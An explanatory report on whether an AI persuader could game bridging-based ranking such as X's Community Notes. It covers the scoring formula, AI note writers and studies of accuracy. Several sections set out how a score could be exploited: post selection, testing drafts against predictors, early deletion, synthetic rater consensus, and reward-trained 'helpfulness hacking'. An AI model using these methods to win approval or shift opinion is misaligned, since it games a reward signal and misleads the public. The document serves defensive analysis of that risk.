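# Whether a capable persuader could optimize content for bridging-based ranking

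## What bridging-based ranking rewards and how the score is computed

Bridging-based ranking gives more visibility to online content that wins approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users write short notes that add context to posts and other users rate them. A note appears under its post for everyone only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past both call it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems, and some writers on AI see them as a partial defense against mass manipulation of public opinion.

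Any such defense has to hold against people and machines that try to get past it. An AI system can draft thousands of notes at little cost, compare them with notes that raters approved before, and submit only the promising ones. If the system or its operator is trying to move opinion in a chosen direction, the bridging score is an obstacle but also a fairly precise description of what to write. How serious this problem is depends heavily on how platforms compute the score.

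### From engagement to bridging

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by the engagement they expect, meaning clicks, likes, comments and reshares. In May 2022, Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher then at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed an alternative in the center's *Bridging-Based Ranking*. He argued that attention turns into money and power, so a platform's ranking rule helps decide which politicians, journalists and entertainers do well, and that engagement ranking favors the divisive ones. He thought the popular reforms of the time would not solve this problem, because a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most and letting users pick their own ranking software leaves the reward for division in place. He wanted platforms to give attention to people who bridge divides, though he called this "not a silver bullet".

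Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) generalized the idea in *Bridging Systems*, defining a system as bridging if it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. They expect conflict to continue in a healthier form and do not want everyone to believe the same things. Their simplest example is a feed with two camps of users. Ranking by engagement puts a post high in a user's feed when similar users liked it, whatever the other camp thinks. Ranking by "diverse approval" puts the post that both camps liked at the top and the most divisive post at the bottom.

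Bridging-based ranking aims to increase understanding and trust, which are harder to measure than approval from two camps. Ovadya and Thorburn also consider signals such as surveys and features of the text, but the systems in wide use count approval. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that optimizing more for bridging means, by definition, optimizing less for engagement, and they leave open how much a platform would lose by doing so. This may be partly why platforms have applied bridging to notes under posts and mostly not to their main feeds.

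In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team at X, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues date the idea for the notes to late 2019. At the time, platforms relied on in-house moderators or partner news organizations to judge claims. Those teams often took days, could cover only a small share of posts, and lacked the trust of many users. Twitter opened a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, with 500 contributors on the first day. At that stage, a note passed if 84% of its ratings were "helpful".

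Under a supermajority rule, if most raters lean the same way, a note that flatters them can pass with almost no support from anyone else. The team also publishes its code and ratings data, so Baxter thought they could not "just naively add up the votes". They tried several other rules, including variants of PageRank (the link-based method behind Google's original search engine), and chose bridging because it did best in their tests and seemed naturally harder to manipulate. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) compared bridging's selections with those of simpler rules in a survey of Twitter users. Democrats found the notes that bridging selected about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten points. Twitter extended the notes to users across the United States in October 2022 and worldwide that December.

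The rule in Meta's *Community Notes*, which covers notes on the company's own platforms, is broadly the same. A note appears only after people who disagreed in earlier ratings agree that it is helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) write in *Gaming Consensus* that TikTok and Google (on YouTube) have also adopted bridging. As far as they know, only X and Meta have disclosed how their bridging works, and both use the same core technique. The numbers below come from X's version.

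### The Community Notes formula

The raw material is a very large and mostly empty table, with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Where a rater has rated a note, the cell holds 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful". Matrix factorization, a technique that became famous through Netflix's contest to predict film ratings, approximates the filled cells with a few numbers for each row and column. In Community Notes the approximation is:

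predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The global mean is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.

- The rater intercept is one rater's leniency. Some people approve of nearly everything they read.

- The rater factor places the rater on the main axis of disagreement, which in the United States runs roughly from left to right.

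- The note factor is the note's tilt along the same axis. Multiplied by the rater factor, it gives the part of a rating that shared viewpoint explains: positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, negative when they lean in opposite directions.

- The note intercept is the approval left over once the other terms have taken their share. This is the bridging score.

X derives the axis from rating histories, so it does not need to know anyone's politics, and nobody labels the notes as left or right. A rater who keeps approving and rejecting the same notes as one cluster of people ends up near that cluster. An optimizer adjusts all the numbers together to minimize the squared error between the predicted and actual ratings.

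The score also depends heavily on regularization, which penalizes large values in the fit. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. A camp's enthusiasm for a note could in principle go into the note intercept or into the product of the factors. Because the penalty on factors is lower, most of it goes there, and the intercept rises only when raters from different parts of the axis approve. The team chose these penalties out of caution, because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm to users and to Twitter's reputation than missing a good one.

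A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 gets helpful status, which X calls "Currently Rated Helpful", and becomes visible to everyone. A note at −0.08 or below is rated not helpful. Notes in between stay at "needs more ratings", and according to Baxter and colleagues, most notes never reach bridging agreement. Under X's published scoring code, a note also cannot hold helpful status if its factor is beyond roughly 0.5 in either direction, however high its intercept.

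The 2022 version fitted the model twice. Before the first fit, it set aside notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It then used the results to give each note a provisional label. Before the second fit, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poorly rated notes. This second round of filtering removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. X has since added more checks against coordinated rating but has kept the formula and the 0.40 threshold.

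The model places raters on a single dimension. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. Half of all notes also had four ratings or fewer, so a model with more dimensions might have fitted noise. They expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew. As of 2026, X still uses one dimension, for what Selvam and colleagues call practical reasons.

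This simple score gives credit for agreement across only one divide, but people disagree about more than left and right. Two raters from opposite ends of that divide may share a national loyalty, or a financial stake in the company that a note discusses. The formula still counts any agreement between them as bridging.

### Two notes with equal approval

The score can distinguish between notes that have the same vote count. In a small example, forty equally lenient raters rate two notes. Thirty of them have a rater factor of −0.5 and ten have a rater factor of +0.5. Each note gets 28 helpful ratings.

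| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the thirty at −0.5 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Approval among the ten at +0.5 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Overall approval | 70% | 70% |
| Slope of the fitted line (note factor) | −0.8 | 0 |
| Height of the line at zero | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Score after subtracting a baseline of 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reaches 0.40? | No | Yes |

If we ignore regularization, the formula for a single note is a straight line that plots approval against the rater factor. The slope is the note factor, and the height at zero is the approval the note would get from a rater in the exact middle. Note A's line falls from 0.9 on one side to 0.1 on the other, crossing the middle at 0.5. Note B's line is flat at 0.7. Part of each line's height at the middle reflects raters' general willingness to approve of things, which is the global mean plus the rater intercept,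 here 0.2. Subtracting it leaves 0.3 for note A and 0.5 for note B, so only note B passes.

Regularization lowers both scores but doesn't change the result. Selvam and colleagues write the objective with the penalties of 0.15 and 0.03 applied at every rating. Under that objective, with the raters held fixed, note A scores about 0.27 and note B about 0.42, so note B narrowly passes.

When the camps are placed symmetrically, a note's score is the unweighted average of their approval rates, minus the baseline. One more approval therefore adds 0.05 to the score if it comes from the group of ten, but less than 0.02 if it comes from the group of thirty. A writer who wants a note to pass should work hardest to persuade whichever side has fewer raters looking at it.

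A note can also pass without a majority on both sides, which is easy to miss in the usual description of bridging. Suppose 25 of the thirty and only 4 of the ten approve. The two approval rates average about 62%, the score is 0.42, and the slope of −0.43 stays inside the limit on the note factor, so the note gets helpful status even though six in ten raters on one side rejected it. Without that limit the result could be more lopsided, since approval rates of 100% and 20% also average 60%. Something like this happens in practice. In the 2022 survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only close to half of Republicans found the notes that the algorithm selected helpful.

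The score is calculated only from ratings, so it doesn't check whether a note is true or why somebody wrote it. A note's wording, links and facts affect the score only through the raters, who may or may not open the source. Baxter defends the system by arguing that raters with a record of disagreement "really tend to only agree" when a note is also very accurate, and that more polarized topics can produce better notes. This is a claim about how people behave, and it could be true of some sets of notes but not others. Baxter was describing notes that human volunteers had written before X let AI systems submit notes.

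### A variant that multiplies

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations that Taiwan has used to make digital policy, applies bridging differently. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorts voters into opinion groups by how they vote and computes a "group-informed consensus" score for each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it (with a small correction for groups that have cast few votes).

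With the 40 raters above, note A would get 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and note B would get 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The note that 25 of the 30 and 4 of the 10 approved would get only 0.33, whereas the Community Notes score puts it just over the threshold. Multiplication penalizes a statement more heavily when one group dislikes it, and the product falls to nearly zero if a whole group rejects it. The method requires deciding where one group ends and the next begins. Wojcik and colleagues used a continuous axis partly to avoid the assumptions that come with such a decision. Polis, like Community Notes, computes its measure from votes alone.

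### Who counts on bridging, and who doubts it

Ovadya first proposed bridging-based ranking to reduce political division. People who worry about AI and public opinion have since taken up the idea, including Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin wrote a long essay on Community Notes in 2023. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he called the system one of his "highlighted champions" of information defense, meaning protection against scams, fakes and misinformation that does not require a benevolent authority to decide what is true. He likes that anyone can inspect the algorithm and that it does not start from one group's idea of good and bad. He also acknowledged that some people find it totally insufficient so far.

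Buterin's praise for bridging concerns ordinary misinformation and the merits of an open rule, and it would be a stretch to cite him for the view that a bridging score can withstand a superhuman persuader. He discusses persuasion by superhuman AI in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which does not mention Community Notes or bridging. There he responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which such an AI ends up controlling the world, and he asks, among other things, what would stop it from talking people out of defending themselves. One of his two answers is a less concentrated information ecosystem. The other is AI that runs on a person's own device and is loyal to that person, so that anyone facing a very capable persuader has a nearly as capable analyst on their side. Buterin thinks universal adoption would be very hard in the time available, and suggests that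 equipping politicians, civil servants and other direct decision makers might be enough.

*Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research group Forethought for AI tools that help people work out what to trust, describes a more ambitious plan called "community notes for everything." Short context cards would appear beside questionable claims anywhere on the web. AI systems would write these notes, at a rough cost of one to ten cents per post. Classifiers would predict which notes a large consensus of readers will find helpful, so that a note could go up before many people had rated it, and readers' actual reactions would serve as a later check. The added speed matters because a note that arrives after a post has gone viral does little good. But a persuader would also want a classifier that predicts consensus, to test drafts. Forethought acknowledges that AI could make matters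 much worse and leaves the risks for a later article.

Some of the doubts come from watching the existing system. In the Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center, a journalism research institute, traced a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, the account behind the claim, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day the note had lost its status. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change, but the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. Another complaint is that readers see no note when raters with a record of disagreement cannot agree on one, even if a proposed note is correct. Coleman answers that a correct note that half the audience considers unfair may inform nobody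 and may reduce trust in the whole system.

Other critics reject the broader hope that defenses will keep pace with AI. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) objects that in the scenario's worst branch nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people can't be given a loyal AI analyst. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why no one had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead. Neither was discussing bridging. Kokotajlo's objection applies to it only in part, because a bridging system relies on the judgment of many human raters rather than on a loyal AI. Yudkowsky's point about timing applies more directly, because a platform has to find the weaknesses in its scoring before someone else exploits them.

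### The score as a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s, but it also applies to schools, where exam results become a worse guide to what pupils know once teachers drill for the exam. The bridging score seems susceptible because it stands in for qualities that are harder to measure (accuracy, usefulness, understanding between camps), and a writer who reaches 0.40 gains an audience.

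But bridging is unusual because its supporters want people to aim for it. Ovadya's plan works only if writers notice that bridging content does well and produce more of it. So evidence that someone is writing for the score doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. The worry combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. A writer can predict the bridging score and raise it. Before submitting anything, a persuader can tell which of several drafts raters will prefer, and can revise until a draft is likely to pass.

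2. A raised score can come apart from accuracy. A calmer tone or a more familiar source may win approval without making the note any truer. Helpfulness hacking means writing in this way, to lift a note's rated helpfulness and leave its accuracy where it was.

3. Approved content can move opinion in a direction that the persuader has chosen. The means might be the selection of posts to annotate, or of the facts to mention, over months and across thousands of notes.

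4. The score then stops being informative. Helpful status tells readers little about a note, because misleading notes obtain it about as often as good ones.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Honest contributors also try to guess what raters will like, and a platform should be pleased when they succeed. A persuader can shift opinion by submitting only true notes, but only on posts by one party's politicians, and so never has to trade truth for approval. The score can remain a good guide to notes in general and still fail on the few topics a persuader cares about. It can also lose its value without any persuader, if enough well-meaning writers adopt the same reassuring style and raters lose one of the cues they used to tell careful notes from careless ones. A persuader may also manipulate the ratings instead of the writing, using accounts under common control to fake agreement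 between opposed raters (synthetic consensus), so that even a badly written note could pass.

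## AI systems that already write for the score

AI programs have been writing notes for human raters to judge since September 2025, when X accepted the first AI note writer. That autumn, the Columbia Journalism Review identified eight such accounts, which wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

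A hobbyist can run an AI program that writes Community Notes. Nathan Young, an independent developer, reports in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025) that his project's notes had more than 700,000 views in three weeks. These programs can propose notes but cannot rate them, and AI-written notes are labeled on the rating form. An AI note therefore reaches Helpful status through the same formula and human raters as any other note.

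### Predicting the score before submission

Anyone can use X's public ratings data to train a model to guess how a particular kind of rater will respond to a draft. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) did this in *Supernotes*, before X let AI systems submit notes. Their starting point was that on 91% of posts that attract a proposed note, no note ever wins enough support to appear. For each post, a language model merged the existing notes in different combinations to write 100 candidate "supernotes", which a simulated jury then evaluated.

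Each juror represents a real rater, described by only two numbers, the rater factor and the rater intercept. A neural network trained on 2.1 million ratings combines those numbers with a numerical summary of the post and the note. It outputs the probability that this rater would choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The program draws one rating at random from those probabilities, because always taking the most likely answer would produce too many "helpful" ratings and inflate the result. It then uses the Community Notes formula to calculate a predicted bridging score for the draft from the jury's ratings. It discards drafts that are argumentative or cite new links, and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains.

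The predictions were good but not precise. On ratings it had not seen in training, the network achieved an AUC of 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When several human notes competed on one post, the jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, about twice as often as chance. With more than three notes, it did so 49% of the time.

De and colleagues then recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants did not know which was which and preferred the supernote 75.2% of the time. The average bridging score was 0.32 for the supernotes and 0.24 for the existing notes.

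Both averages are below the 0.40 needed for Helpful status, even though De and colleagues used only posts where the jury predicted that the supernote would score above 0.40. Part of the shortfall may come from the small sample, since each note got only about five ratings and the formula tends to pull sparsely rated notes toward zero. But the highest of 100 predictions also tends to be an overestimate. A persuader that tests drafts on a simulated jury should therefore expect lower scores from real raters, and the more drafts it tests, the larger the share of the predicted gain that may be error.

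A follow-up experiment tested the jury's contribution by asking twenty people to compare supernotes, which the jury had picked, with randomly chosen candidates from the same language model. They preferred the supernotes 61.5% of the time. When both texts drew on the same existing notes, and so differed mostly in wording, they preferred the supernotes 59.1% of the time, with a confidence interval that reached down to 50%. The supernotes' advantage over human notes probably came more from merging several incomplete notes into one than from choosing the phrasing the jury liked best.

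*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the model that writes the notes, rather than only choosing among its drafts, through "reinforcement learning from community feedback." Developers already train chatbots to produce answers that a small group of human labelers prefer. Under this proposal, they would instead predict ratings from many types of user, combine them into an expected note intercept, which is the bridging score, and train the model to maximize it.

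They warned that a model rewarded only for its notes' scores might learn helpfulness hacking or settle into a single bland style, which they call "optimally inoffensive". They suggested rewarding novel notes as well as high-scoring ones. Three of them worked on Community Notes at X. By June 2026, X was running its own AI note writer, trained on Community Notes data.

### X's Community Writer

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes this program, the Community Writer, in enough detail to follow a note from start to finish. All six authors work on Community Notes for X, so the paper is the company's account of its own product. They have also released the code. The program uses the same public interface as AI writers built by outside developers, and its notes are scored the same way.

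It first chooses posts from feeds that the interface supplies. These feeds contain posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by an indirect signal such as asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The smallest feed holds posts that several users have asked about, and the largest includes posts with a single indirect signal. A model then estimates whether a post is likely to get a Helpful note from anybody, using the post's text, its views and replies, and its author's history with Community Notes. In the largest feed, the model discards 83% of posts but keeps about three quarters of those on which a human-written note reached Helpful status.

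Two versions of Grok then research each post on the web and on X, and each may write up to three drafts or decline to write any. One is a general-purpose model working from detailed instructions. The other, called CN Grok, was further trained based on what people previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe that training only in general terms and do not say whether it used a predicted bridging score as the reward, as Li and colleagues had proposed.

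The program picks the best draft from each version using ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on the outcomes of past notes and the tags raters gave them. The model estimates whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion. X offers ClaimOpinion to every AI note writer through the interface, so an outside persuader can get a first estimate of a draft's chances without building a simulated jury.

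The chosen drafts still have to get past several filters:

- A version of Grok trained to predict Helpful status judges each draft in the context of its post. It is stricter when fewer users have asked for a note.

- A second filter compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a recognizable mistake.

- For posts with images or video, a third filter checks screenshots of the cited pages against the media in the post.

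The screenshot filter mainly checks evidence. The other two filters assess whether raters will approve a note, though they may also reject one with a bad source or an obvious error.

After submission, the program checks for new ratings every minute. The interface groups them by whether the rater factor is negative, near zero or positive, so the writer can see how each side is reacting. A fairly simple statistical model predicts the note's final status from these counts, and the program can delete a note after as few as three ratings. If a note stays up without reaching Helpful status, the program drafts a new version after one hour and again after three, and submits it if it differs enough from the original. X is also testing "collaborative notes", which use feedback more directly. An AI writes a draft, and contributors' ratings and comments help shape it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated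 Community Notes* (2026) examines these notes.

Miller and colleagues froze the system for four weeks, from June 2 to June 29, 2026, and counted what came out of each stage.

| Source of posts | Posts | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note | Helpful as share of submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 | 10.5% |
| Large feed | 64,627 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 | 7.9% |
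| XL feed | 181,702 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 | 9.6% |
| XXL feed | 682,889 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 | 10.5% |
| Second attempts | 182,143 | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 | 5.2% |
| Revisions | 37,388 | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 | 5.7% |
| Total | | 239,850 | 40,050 | 3,637 | 9.1% |

A post can appear in more than one row, but each row counts it only once even if the models wrote several drafts for it, so the total number of texts was higher. By this count, the program submitted about 40,000 of about 240,000 drafts, and about 3,600 reached Helpful status, or about one in 11 submissions and one in 66 drafts.

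The last column is evidence that the program can predict its chances of success. The XXL feed is 57 times the size of the small one and contains a much lower proportion of posts that deserve a note. If the program had submitted every draft, its success rate should have been much lower on the XXL feed. But it submitted only 12% of its drafts from that feed, compared with 28% from the small one, and succeeded equally often with both.

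Over the four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, but received only 22% of all ratings. Its share of ratings is low partly because notes deleted after three or four ratings stop receiving more. The low share doesn't show that raters are easier to convince. Miller and colleagues also report that X had 86% more Helpful notes per day in September 2026 than before AI writers arrived. Many of those notes appear on posts that no human annotated.

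The program's share of Helpful notes is high partly because it writes so many. DiResta (2026), in a *Briefing* item written with Indicator's staff, found that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts reach Helpful status once deleted notes are counted. Other leading AI writers have about the same success rate, and some of the most prolific human writers have a higher one. Miller and colleagues find a higher success rate for the Community Writer than for other AI writers, but they leave out notes that got too few ratings to judge and pool all the other AI writers, including the weak ones. They acknowledge not controlling for cost or for which feeds each writer used. DiResta points out that X can run Grok and search its own platform for free, whereas an outsider would have to pay for 240,000 drafts.

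### A field test on the same posts

A high success rate could come from good writing or from a good choice of posts. Comparing AI and human notes on the same posts helps separate the two. Li and Bakker (2026) made this comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, using their own AI writer, which submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on some of the same posts, and together the notes drew 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

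The program was simpler than X's. One model (Grok 4 Fast) gathered evidence, and another (GPT-5 mini) decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. Neither had special training on ratings. But Li and Bakker wrote the instructions with bridging in mind. They told the first model to find sources from the left, center and right, and the second to write notes that people with different viewpoints would approve. They also ran each note through ClaimOpinion before submitting it.

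They kept the formula's 0-to-1 coding of ratings and fitted a statistical model that allows for each rater's leniency and for differences between notes. Among raters in the exact center, AI notes scored 0.104 higher than human notes. The gain depends on the rater factor *f* as follows:

gain = 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

For left-leaning raters with a factor of −0.5, the gain is still 0.100. At +0.5 it is only 0.013, and beyond about +0.55 it turns negative, which implies under this model that strongly right-leaning raters prefer the human notes. A second version of the model, which sorts raters into three groups, gives similar results. The table shows these results alongside the raw percentages of "helpful" ratings.

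| Raters | Estimated gain for AI notes | "Helpful" ratings, AI notes | "Helpful" ratings, human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 0.098 | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get more positive ratings across the political spectrum. The percentages support this, although the advantage among right-leaning raters is only half of that among left-leaning raters. In the statistical model, which also adjusts for who did the rating, the gain among right-leaning raters is 0.012, so small that it could easily be chance. The choice of sources may partly explain the difference between left and right, though Li and Bakker did not test this. The AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes several times as often as humans did, while humans more often cited other posts on X.

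This one-sided pattern limits how much the AI writer gains in bridging score, because the formula attributes part of the rise in approval to shared viewpoint. With two equal and opposite camps and no regularization, approval gains of 0.095 in one camp and 0.012 in the other would raise the bridging score by their average, about 0.05, or half the headline figure.

The AI notes nevertheless reached Helpful status less often than the human ones, at 13% against 18%. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. X releases posts to AI writers only after enough users have flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have longer to collect ratings, and the median human note had 51 ratings while the median AI note had 22. According to Li and Bakker, the penalty that pulls a note's score toward zero is a fixed amount, while the evidence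 pulling it up grows with every rating, so a good note with few ratings still gets a low score. (This would not hold if the penalty applied at every rating, as in Selvam and colleagues' version of the formula.)

The gap closes when the two kinds of note have a similar chance to collect ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reached Helpful status. Among notes that appeared within an hour of each other on the same post, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

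Li and Bakker's main test of the bridging score uses only raters who rated every note on a given post, so that the same people judged the AI and human notes on that post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. When they recomputed the bridging scores from these ratings alone, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about 0.02 after adjusting for differences between posts. Both averages are low partly because each note had only about eight ratings left.

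AI and human notes did about equally well in direct comparisons. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings matched 71% of the time. When they differed, the AI note got the higher rating 54% of the time. In Li and Bakker's comparison of the notes' scores on X, the AI note scored higher in 52% of pairings, or 46% when each post counted equally.

Raters' tags suggest that the AI notes did better on sourcing and tone. Raters who liked the AI notes were more likely to credit them with good sources (58%, against 51% for human notes) and unbiased language (48% against 46%). Raters who disliked them were less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). They called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones. They more often said that no note was needed (37% against 26%), and the program did sometimes correct jokes.

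This was a weak attempt to raise the score by current standards. It used a small model that wasn't trained on the ratings, and it submitted one version of each note without simulating a jury. It still matched human contributors who had volunteered to write on those posts, and its share of notes reaching Helpful status was higher than that of 85% of human writers on the platform. A persuader with a stronger model and the Community Writer's published code would start with an advantage over this system.

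### Results across all AI writers

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers more writers with a looser comparison. R Street, an American think tank that uses the results to argue against European-style regulation of platforms, analyzed 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. It found that 18.0% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The difference was larger on political topics, where the rates were 15.8% for AI notes and 5.7% for human notes. On war and conflict, they were 13.2% and 7.1%. People expect bridging to be hardest on these subjects, and a persuader would most want to succeed on them.

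R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of notes with a final verdict that were rated helpful. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. This measure leaves out notes still waiting for ratings. It also leaves out notes that X's system held back because they pleased one camp but not the other, which is a serious omission when judging how well a program writes for a bridging score. A writer can also improve its rate by deleting notes before raters turn them down.

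The comparison of 18.0% with 8.9% is also weak because AI and human writers cover different posts. AI writers work from feeds of posts that users have already flagged. Humans can write on anything, and many human notes deal with cryptocurrency spam or say that a post is not misleading. In Li and Bakker's sample, the human notes were on posts that the AI had also chosen, and 18% of those human notes reached Helpful status, about twice the human average in R Street's data. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the periods and the mix of posts differ, but they suggest a large part of the AI advantage comes from writing on promising posts.

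R Street attributes the advantage mainly to quality, and its analysis of raters' tags agrees with Li and Bakker's. Raters praised AI notes for addressing the claim and for their sources, and were less likely to find them argumentative. Half of all unhelpful ratings of AI notes included the complaint that no note was needed. Some of R Street's examples are accurate corrections of posts that were plainly jokes. Young's first version had the same problem, and his results improved after he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. Such filtering raises an AI writer's success rate without changing how it writes the remaining notes.

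### How much the writing itself adds

A program can therefore predict the bridging score well enough to be useful, and AI writers win Helpful status more often than the average human. Most of their success seems to come from being selective. The Community Writer discards most posts in the largest feed, then rejects five drafts out of six, and it quickly gives up on notes that start badly. Better text for a given post has a smaller effect in every test that isolates it. The wording the simulated jury chose won 59% of comparisons, while Li and Bakker's notes gained about 0.02 in score with the same raters. Supernotes gained more, 0.08, but they could draw on several human notes, and De and colleagues tested them only where they expected good results.

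Most submissions still fail, though usually because too few people rate them. A note needs about ten ratings to reach Helpful status, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes in the undecided category had fewer. The 91% failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of these notes would have passed with enough raters, and it could fall if X found more raters or directed them to AI notes. R Street recommends directing raters to notes from AI writers with good records.

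A persuader gains more from choosing which posts to write notes on than from improving the text of a note. If it wants a note on one particular post, perhaps a viral claim about a candidate the day before an election, it can only improve the text, and one side may reject every version. A persuader that cares only about shifting overall opinion can, like the Community Writer, draft notes on every post that touches its subject and submit those that the predictor favors. It loses little when most of them never appear.

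## Whether a high score means accurate content

An AI note writer's success rate counts the notes that raters approved, and some of those notes may be wrong, since a false note can pass if raters on both sides believe it. There is also plenty of evidence that true notes fail, which can happen when one side rejects them. No published study has directly tested whether a writer trained hard on the score would get more false notes approved.

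### How a note could win approval without being accurate

The helpfulness hacking that Li and colleagues warned about could arise without any intent to deceive, because training on ratings strengthens whatever habits raise a note's score, including any unrelated to accuracy. They expect the risk to grow as models improve. A stronger model can assemble what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim, and raters will find errors harder to spot.

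How much accuracy suffers depends on how raters check a note. They see a few sentences and usually a link. If most of them open the link, a writer gains little by misdescribing the source. If they only check that the link leads to a respectable outlet, the writer can cite a real article that doesn't support the note. Telling the truth may also be the easiest way to win approval, since a false note has to get past raters who know the subject. In that case, training on the score would mostly produce true notes, at least until the writer became very good at inventing support.

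Counting false statements would not detect their other worry, the bland style. Suppose a post gets a crime statistic wrong. A writer who avoids anything either side might dislike could link to the official figures and explain how the police collect them, without ever saying that the post is wrong. Readers would learn very little from this response, even though everything in it was true.

### What raters have rewarded so far

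Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, in which Matthew Allen and colleagues examined Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favorable subject for such a test because good sources are easy to find. The notes were also written before AI writers arrived, when nobody was training models for the task. X's team still relied on this result in September 2026 to describe Community Notes as accurate, although by then the company's own AI program was writing about half of the notes readers saw.

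Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, got a less favorable result for health notes in general. They put 634 notes that raters had found helpful through three checks in turn: whether the cited evidence was relevant to the post, whether the note represented that evidence without exaggeration or selective framing, and whether the note helped the reader. Only 73% passed all three. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

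A note can fail these checks because its source is off-topic, even if everything in it is true, so this doesn't mean that 27% of approved health notes are false. Language models also did the checking, and they may be biased toward fluent writing. That would matter for the team's finding that notes by language models were more accurate than notes by people. Still, the second check covers notes that cite a real study but overstate what it found, which a simple true-or-false test can miss.

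Slanted wording is another way to mislead without saying anything false. In *Truth with a Twist*, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026) tested whether raters penalize it. They used an automatic classifier to look for 23 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling, slogans and appeals to fear, in about two million notes from before September 2025. They expected notes with more of these techniques to get lower ratings, but the ratings were slightly higher. The correlation was only 0.039, where 1 is a perfect relationship, so a writer would gain almost nothing by adding persuasive language of every kind.

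Some individual techniques had larger effects. The table shows Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random note with the technique has a higher average rating than a random note without it, minus the chance that it has a lower one.

| Technique | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| Consequential oversimplification (one step leads to a chain of bad results) | +0.255 |
| Causal oversimplification (a single cause for something with several) | +0.115 |
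| Appeal to hypocrisy | +0.114 |
| Loaded language | +0.041 |
| Straw man | −0.068 |
| Guilt by association | −0.088 |
| Flag waving | −0.142 |

These are differences in average ratings, not bridging scores, so a technique that one large group likes could raise a note's average rating and still lower its bridging score. The comparison also doesn't control for subject. A warning that a link will empty the reader's crypto wallet might count as consequential oversimplification, but raters tend to like notes about scams, so its high rating may be due to the subject. The lower ratings for flag waving and guilt by association are easier to interpret, because these techniques flatter one group or attack another. A model trained on ratings would probably learn to avoid both, but would be less likely to learn to stop oversimplifying.

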